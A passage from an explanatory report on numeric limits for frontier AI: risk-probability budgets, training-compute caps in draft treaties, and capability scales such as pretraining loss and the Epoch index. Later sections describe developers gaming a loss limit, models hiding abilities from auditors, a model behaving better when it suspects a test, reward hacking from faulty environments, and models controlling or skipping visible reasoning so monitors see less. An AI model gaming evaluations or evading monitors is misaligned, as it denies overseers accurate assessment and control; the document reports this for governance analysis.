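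In the earlier pathogen example, the risk of 1 in 10,000 is 100 times the model's share. If the chances of an attempt (50 per cent) and of getting past the safeguards (1 per cent) stay the same, the highest acceptable chance *c* that the attack then succeeds is given by

0.5 × 0.01 × *c* = 0.000001

so *c* = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. A developer whose tests suggested a higher chance would have to improve its safeguards before release. To keep *c* at the original 2 per cent, for instance, it would need safeguards that fail only 1 time in 10,000.

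Even with rough numbers, the method helps a company compare different risks. A company that sets its capability limits for hacking and biology separately may accept far more danger from one than from the other without realising it. If it estimates expected deaths for both, it can see the difference and focus its safety work where it does the most good. Companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is, which can make some limits too strict and others too lax.

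Koessler and colleagues think that even the link from risk limits to capability limits should be loose for now. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its regulator or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to cancel the release. They would give risk limits more weight as the estimates improve, and they consider regulators, not companies, the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

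### Risk models of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed attempts to calculate AI risk so far concern cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a six-step method in which analysts choose specific scenarios and estimate how often someone attempts each one, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to several kinds of attack. Its estimates come from a panel of human experts and, as an experiment, from language models simulating experts. Both groups used AI models' scores on hacking tests to judge how much AI would help an attacker at each step.

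In simplified form, the expected damage is

attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI doubles each of the four quantities, the damage rises 16-fold. Errors also multiply, so if each estimate could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 16 in either direction.

For cybercrime, researchers can at least compare such results with actual losses. If a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and losses stayed flat, they would know that something was wrong with the model. This check may become less useful as criminals adopt AI for routine work. Jackson and colleagues warn that researchers will then find it harder to observe attacks made without AI, and so to tell how much difference AI makes. For a catastrophe that has never happened, researchers have no losses to compare with a model's predictions.

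An alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link has a probability that analysts can update when new evidence arrives. It can include defences as well as attacks, and it doesn't require analysts to assume that everything is independent. But a standard network can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other, and experts have to supply many more probabilities as it grows.

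Neither method covers disasters the analysts have not thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while another independently estimates their likelihood and cost, as an insurance underwriter would. This should lengthen the list of known dangers, but nobody can tell how much of the total risk the list still leaves out. The EU code requires "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but in September 2026 Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are.

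### Objections to a probability limit

The main objection is that nobody could verify the estimates. A low estimate can also be misleading because the calculation behind it may be wrong, as Toby Ord and colleagues argued in 2010 about the safety of particle colliders. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the model's share of the budget and 10,000 times the calculated figure.

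Developers would also have a reason to make their estimates look low, and an estimate can depend heavily on one convenient assumption. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX, for example, assumed that pilots would quickly correct a fault in a new flight-control system. Two crews could not, and their crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors estimate separate steps of a scenario, so that none of them controls the final figure. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but it wouldn't help if all the assessors lacked the same information.

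Stated probabilities of catastrophe aren't always calculated. When a researcher at an AI company puts the chance of doom at 10 per cent, the figure can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Adding up such figures as if they were accident rates would give a total with little meaning.

Another objection is that many of the people at risk from AI have not consented to it. Airline passengers choose to fly, and people near a reactor can usually vote for the government that licenses it. An AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that have no AI developers and no say over those that do. Speaking to Whitworth, Russell asked what entitles those who want to build AI as fast as possible to risk everyone's extinction without consent. NDTV reports that he has urged governments to set acceptable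 levels of risk for each type of consequence. According to Fortune (2026), he also believes the heads of the main AI companies want to stop racing but can't stop alone, which is an argument for a limit that applies to all of them.

Supporters of a probability limit reply that companies and governments already accept some risk whenever they let a model go ahead, and that refusing to name the number only hides this choice. This is a good answer to the objection about consent, since people can't agree to a risk, or reject it, without knowing roughly how large it is. It is also a good answer to people who think it wrong to put a figure on human lives, because regulators of reactors and chemical plants do so routinely.

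A shared limit is a weaker answer to the problem of verification. A government that permits a release shows that it was willing to take the risk, but not that it knew how large the risk was. A written limit of 1 in a million would make the government's intention clearer, but it would not give inspectors a way to tell a model with a 1 in a million risk from one with a 1 in 10,000 risk.

Inspectors may not need that much precision to detect a serious breach. Evan Hubinger estimates the extinction risk at 1 per cent a year or more, which is at least 100 times the limit in the worked example. If a developer's own safety staff thought its next model was that dangerous, the developer could hardly certify the risk at 1 in a million. A regulator could refuse permission on that basis without knowing the exact probability. To grant permission, it would need evidence of safety that nobody yet knows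 how to produce.

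## Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute is the most physical of the four candidate numbers, because the operations it limits have to happen on real chips over a known time:

*training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds of training*

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. A developer that runs 10,000 of them at half speed for 100 days (8.6 million seconds) uses about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer knows these figures before training starts, so a regulator could refuse permission before the model exists. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but its draft treaty limits compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

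Advanced chips are also hard to make in secret. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, only three firms produce the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Ownership is concentrated too. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

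Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

### Three draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), the earliest of three detailed drafts, would ban civilian and military AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so taken literally it would outlaw many existing models. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025.

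MIRI's own draft has the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but applies it only to new training. People could keep using older models but could not train any of them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who stayed below the monitoring limit would therefore need a long time to break the cap.

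Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which models above a compute threshold would be audited during development. National AI safety institutes would choose the threshold and conduct the audits. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. A developer that satisfied the auditors could train a model of any size.

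| Draft | Ban on new training above | Oversight above | Who could change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | A planned international agency |
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed limit | Not specified | AI safety institutes |

Other thresholds are higher. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. These thresholds trigger different duties, which partly explains why they differ, but no experiment has identified a level at which danger begins. MIRI calls its numbers best guesses. It chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it expects models trained with less compute to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and because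 it wanted some margin for better algorithms. Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its data, used about 500 times MIRI's limit.

MIRI's precedent for a numeric cap is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But each year developers can train a better model with the same 10²⁴ FLOP, while a 150-kiloton explosion stays equally powerful.

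### Effective compute

Researchers describe this improvement with the idea of effective compute, the amount of compute that would have been needed to get the same result with an earlier year's methods:

*effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain*

If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a constant cap *C* permits *C* × *g*ᵗ of effective compute after *t* years. With a threefold gain each year, the permitted amount is ten times the original when 3ᵗ = 10, which gives

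*t* = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, then about two years into a treaty, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began. Governments would have to divide the cap by three every year to keep effective compute constant.

Efficiency may be growing much faster than that. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. The estimate is Ho's own, not Epoch's, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold a year,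 based on how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given test score has fallen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older range of twofold to sixfold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a constant cap permits ten times the effective compute | Cap needed after three years to match 10²⁴ FLOP at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²² |
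| 10× | 1 year | 10²¹ |
| 50× | 7 months | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would take two years before 16 unmonitored H100s could match the original 10²⁴ FLOP run in a week. With a threefold annual improvement, it would take about four.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the first control to fail is inspectors' ability to find hidden clusters. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. But that many chips at full speed can perform 10²⁴ operations in just over a day, so even at the original cap inspectors would also need sales records, informants and site visits.

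### Would efficiency grow as fast under a cap?

Past efficiency gains may overstate what developers could achieve under a cap, because some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain it measured to one such change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. In its experiments, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the measured gain therefore came from the growth in training compute, which a cap would stop.

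*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that efficiency grew 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which only 2.6-fold was independent of scale. The scale-independent gain works out to about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, effective compute under a constant cap would take about 26 years to grow tenfold.

This is probably too optimistic about a cap. The experiments behind the scale-dependence finding used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed limit, and left out improvements in training data, which Ho considers another important source of progress. Davidson (2026) also argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that companies probably measure their efficiency gains every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so its growth would not inflate their figures much.

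Even with fast efficiency gains, a constant cap on training compute would slow progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year without a cap and tenfold with one. A tenfold increase would then take a year instead of seven months. If efficiency only triples each year, the same increase would take 2.1 years with the cap instead of about ten months.

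### Compute after pretraining

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of a model's training. Developers then improve the model with further training, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on this later stage with a smaller model. A cap on pretraining alone would not cover the later training, so MIRI's draft counts both stages.

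A small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, can still adapt a finished model to new tasks. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1 per cent is 10²³ FLOP, the most further training that MIRI would allow for an older model.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. In an early example that Ho describes, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. If a treaty left older models in use, developers could distil them unless the rules specifically prohibited it.

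A training cap also leaves out inference, the computing a model does when people use it. A model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and picks the best. People can afford more of this each year. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

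Limiting inference would be much harder than limiting training. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few. If dangerous uses needed a lot of inference, they might be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitored. Otherwise, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters as well.

### Keeping the cap effective

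The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the cap, and all three drafts allow it to be changed. MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If either refused, the old limit would return and, as algorithms improved, would permit a more capable model every month.

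MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Banning research is far more intrusive than limiting large computers. Barnett warns that a ban would also be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so delaying the ban could permanently weaken the cap.

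### When could governments raise the cap?

A treaty would also need a way to loosen the limit once AI development became safer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked for precedents in eight treaty regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None had specific criteria for ending the agreement. Most of their termination provisions dealt with countries that wanted to leave before the goal had been met.

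Finke then used four criteria to grade seven types of condition for raising a compute cap. The first is accuracy, which means that the condition tracks the real danger even if companies try to manipulate it. The second is verifiability, which means that all parties can tell when the condition has been met. The other two are how much freedom governments keep and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

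| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No provision for relaxing the cap | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
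| Expiry after a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Conditions to be written later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

Preparedness, the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. Finke calls how to measure it an open problem. An expert council could estimate the chance of extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments would have chosen to count FLOP because they could not verify the probability of catastrophe, and they would then need that probability to decide when to stop.

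A period without incidents is easier to check. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause incidents, and a good record with the permitted models would not show that more capable models were safe.

Finke recommends keeping the cap in force for a first phase of five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

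An expiring cap avoids having to settle the conditions before anyone knows enough to write them. But an extension requires agreement, so a government that wanted to end the cap could refuse to extend it. Finke acknowledges that capability would also keep rising while the cap was in force. After five years, a constant cap would permit 243 times the original effective compute if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and 100,000 times if it rose tenfold each year.

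### How far a cap resembles a carbon budget

A compute cap and a carbon budget both replace an outcome people care about with a physical quantity they can count. But a carbon budget is a total for the whole world, while a compute cap applies separately to each training run. If 1,000 developers each trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, they would all comply. Their total of 10²⁷ FLOP would be a poor measure of the danger, because 1,000 separate models are not equivalent to one model trained with 1,000 times the compute. A stocktake could show whether anyone had broken the cap, but it could not add up national figures to calculate a gap. A limit on worldwide chip production, which Koopmanschap and Barten found in two of the eight proposals they compared, would come closer to a shared total.

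Scientists also derive the carbon budget from a temperature limit, using a relationship that hardly changes from year to year. Nobody has derived 10²⁴ FLOP from an acceptable level of risk, and the relationship between compute and capability changes every year. Technical progress weakens a compute cap, because better algorithms let developers build more dangerous models without exceeding it, whereas cheaper solar panels help countries stay within a carbon budget.

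## Limits on measured capability

Some compute thresholds already miss highly capable models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, which put them below the threshold in California's SB 53. A capability limit would apply however little compute a developer needed to reach that capability.

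A limit on AI capability requires a scale for measuring it. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures on two possible scales, pretraining loss and a capability index, and disagreed about which to use. Their exchange is the closest AI developers have come to proposing an equivalent of the temperature scale used for climate targets.

### How pretraining loss works

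A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss depends on the probabilities *p* that it gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text it had not seen before:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Suppose a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Its loss would be (0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 4 = 0.83. A perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers also use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.3, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

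Predicting text well can take a good deal of understanding. For instance, following a proof helps in predicting its last line. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques in AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor.

OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the company has tested its models on internal code kept out of their training data. Pachocki published the results on 22 November 2026. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

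| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.73 | 48% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki wrote that he did not know what the capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 would be, and that researchers might not be testing for them yet. He also expected current methods of checking models to become less reliable. One such method is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour.

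Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set the next limit. He did not say what the first limit should be.

Loss is useful for setting limits because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and keeps falling after models reach full marks on ordinary tests. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before later stages that may carry their own risks. Unlike a FLOP count, loss also reflects improvements in algorithms.

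A stocktake could use such a limit by comparing the agreed figure with the lowest loss any developer had reached, without adding up a total across developers. That suits weakest-link dangers, because the comparison would reveal a single developer past the limit even if all the others had stopped.

Loss has no known relation to harm. Climate scientists can estimate how much coral would die at 1.5°C and at 2°C, but nobody can estimate the harm at losses of 0.73 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from recent progress, so a limit there would be a focal point for agreement. In Barrett's model, countries avoided crossing a threshold when they knew where it was, but not when its location was uncertain. Developers approaching 0.70 would face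 an uncertain threshold.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Companies' losses are hard to compare. Evaluators can't tell from a loss figure which dangerous tasks a model can do. The figure also leaves out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle.

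The published curve may also have flaws. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

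### What the chief executives promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. He suggested that a discussion of perplexity could help the companies set the standards they had promised under the White House accord. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay in favour of shared limits, but it gives no figure for any of them. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", but the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, The Rupture Brief reports.

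Dario Amodei had already called for developers to coordinate on a slower pace in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Pachocki linked to. In a sequel published the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei also set out five elements that AI legislation should include, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also proposed that a company wait a set number of days after training a stronger model before using it for AI research.

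The pause and the delay are measured in time, and neither company tied them to a level of capability. A six-week delay slows a developer by the same amount whether its next model turns out to be harmless or dangerous. Such a delay is easier to carry out than a capability limit because nobody has to agree on a scale, but a stocktake could not use it to measure progress.

### Why losses from two companies don't compare

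Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model, in 2023, to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. Each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is more predictable than other code, so Anthropic's figures are far below OpenAI's even though its models are not that much better at prediction.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, as David Manheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day Pachocki's post appeared. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so its tokens are shorter and easier to predict. After "photosyn", for example, almost any model can guess "thesis". A model that uses shorter tokens can therefore have a lower loss per token without being better.

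The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the file. Suppose Company A's tokenizer divides a 750-byte file into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.90 per token. Company B's tokenizer divides the same file into 320 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.703 per token.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
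| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.703 |
| Total loss | 250 × 0.90 = 225 | 320 × 0.703 = 225 |
| Loss per byte | 225 ÷ 750 = 0.30 | 225 ÷ 750 = 0.30 |

The two models predict the file equally well. But under a limit of 0.70 per token, company B would have to stop almost immediately, while company A could keep improving its model until the model's total loss on the file was 250 × 0.70 = 175, or 0.23 per byte. A per-byte limit would stop both companies at the same total loss.

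Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is easy, but Manheim's complaint was partly that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

A shared test file would also be necessary, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could produce one without much trouble. The file would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well, and the developer would have to stop too early.

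### Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing the data and released Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it would make a poor basis for a limit.

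The most damaging is that pretraining loss doesn't register the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. Those gains can be large. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
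|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. Under a loss limit of 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

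Mowshowitz had noticed the same thing in OpenAI's curve, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of the progress of those years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the opposite mismatch. OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but index scores had not accelerated comparably.

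A loss limit would still be of some use, because reinforcement learning can achieve more when it starts from a better pretrained model. But Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent such an AI.

### How developers could game a loss limit

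A limit on how low a model's loss may go would give developers a reason to make the loss look higher than it is, whereas they usually want tests to show their models at their best. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to every token containing a Z, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test file would make its loss infinite.

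An inspector would notice that, but milder versions also work. Suppose a model with a true loss of 0.70 gives a probability of one in a million to some symbol that makes up 1 per cent of the test file. Each occurrence then adds −ln 0.000001 = 13.8 to the total. The average rises to about

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.83

and the model appears weaker than the one that first produced major mathematical results.

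Kaplan's examples are less crude, and a developer could have innocent reasons for them. It could change how quickly it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train the model to do something other than predict the next token. Either change could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse. Neither customers nor staff care about pretraining loss itself, so the developer would lose almost nothing by raising it. A developer that wanted to lower its index score, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie about the test.

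Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect them to catch flagrant gaming of the limit. In other cases, it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company that switches to a new training method might be evading the limit or might have found a better method.

### Could the limit make training more dangerous?

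Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning. He considers this riskier because a model trained this way learns whatever earns the reward, including tricks its developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a mistake in even one rule can teach a model bad habits. Another Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), says the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

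His main new evidence comes from automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. Anthropic ran them on four models of different sizes that had entered the later stages of training at the same time. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67.

Kaplan rightly calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better only when it suspected one. The comparison also suggests that models with stronger pretraining behave better, whereas the objection to the limit is that heavier reinforcement learning makes models behave worse. Testing that objection directly would require giving the same pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning.

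OpenAI has reason to fear stronger pretraining instead, because it has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this finding and reports that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5.1, is better than earlier ones at controlling its chain of thought on request. He argues that the models doing the monitoring will also improve, and that limiting only pretraining would still be the greater risk. Neither company has published evidence that settles the matter. Limiting both stages would avoid a choice between the two risks.

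### Progress that piles up behind the limit

Research can continue under a limit on finished models. Suppose developers stay at 0.70 for a year while their researchers discover methods that would have taken them to 0.66. When the limit is lifted, or when one company breaks it, the next model can go straight to 0.66, and nobody will have had a chance to study the models in between. Thieves could also steal the unused methods during the year and pass them to a developer outside the agreement.

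Larsen and colleagues regard this as one of the main weaknesses of the proposal and would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. They support a loss limit even without that restriction, because they think the extra time to prepare would outweigh faster progress later in most cases. The limit might also stay in place, or governments might raise it gradually.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, was more doubtful and preferred caps on compute. He argued that nobody can get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If so, Pachocki's milestone has the same problem as Finke's conditions for raising a compute cap. Developers can agree on when to stop much more easily than on what would justify continuing.

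### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The measure that Kaplan used to criticise loss is itself a candidate for the common scale. Epoch AI built its index with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its basic form, the method estimates an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, so that

*expected score* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

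where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and *a* = 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 would be expected to score 27 per cent, one with 150 would score 50 per cent, and one with 160 would score 73 per cent. Because the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, not every model has to take every test, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes. Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones.

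The units of Epoch AI's capability scale are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius. Epoch sets the scale by giving two well-known AI models fixed scores, as Celsius set his by the freezing and boiling points of water. But a rise from 130 to 140 on Epoch's scale is not necessarily the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160, because the spacing depends on the statistical model and the benchmarks used.

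Unlike loss, the index measures the finished model, including whatever reinforcement learning has added. But this means the score is available only once the model exists. By then the developer may already be using the model, and thieves could steal it.

Capability scores are also too imprecise to show reliably whether a model is over a limit close to its score. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 (uncertainty range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). If governments set a limit of 162, the central estimates would put the first model just over it and the second just under, but both ranges include 162, so either model could be on the other side. The choice of tests matters even more. On Anthropic's version of the index, which includes internal tests, Fable 5 scores 169.9, more than 7 points higher than on Epoch AI's. An agreement would therefore have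 to specify which version of the index its limit applies to.

Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, evaluators can tell that it is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it is. This is inconvenient when ranking models, but it is a serious problem for a capability limit, which has to work for the most capable model.

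A general index averages over different abilities. Two models could both score 160 even if one excels at pure mathematics and the other at breaking into computers. AI companies' safety frameworks deal with this by setting a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. Separate thresholds reflect the danger better, but they don't provide a single number for a shared goal.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

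Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements:

- the finished model's overall capability, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it;
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people are still involved.

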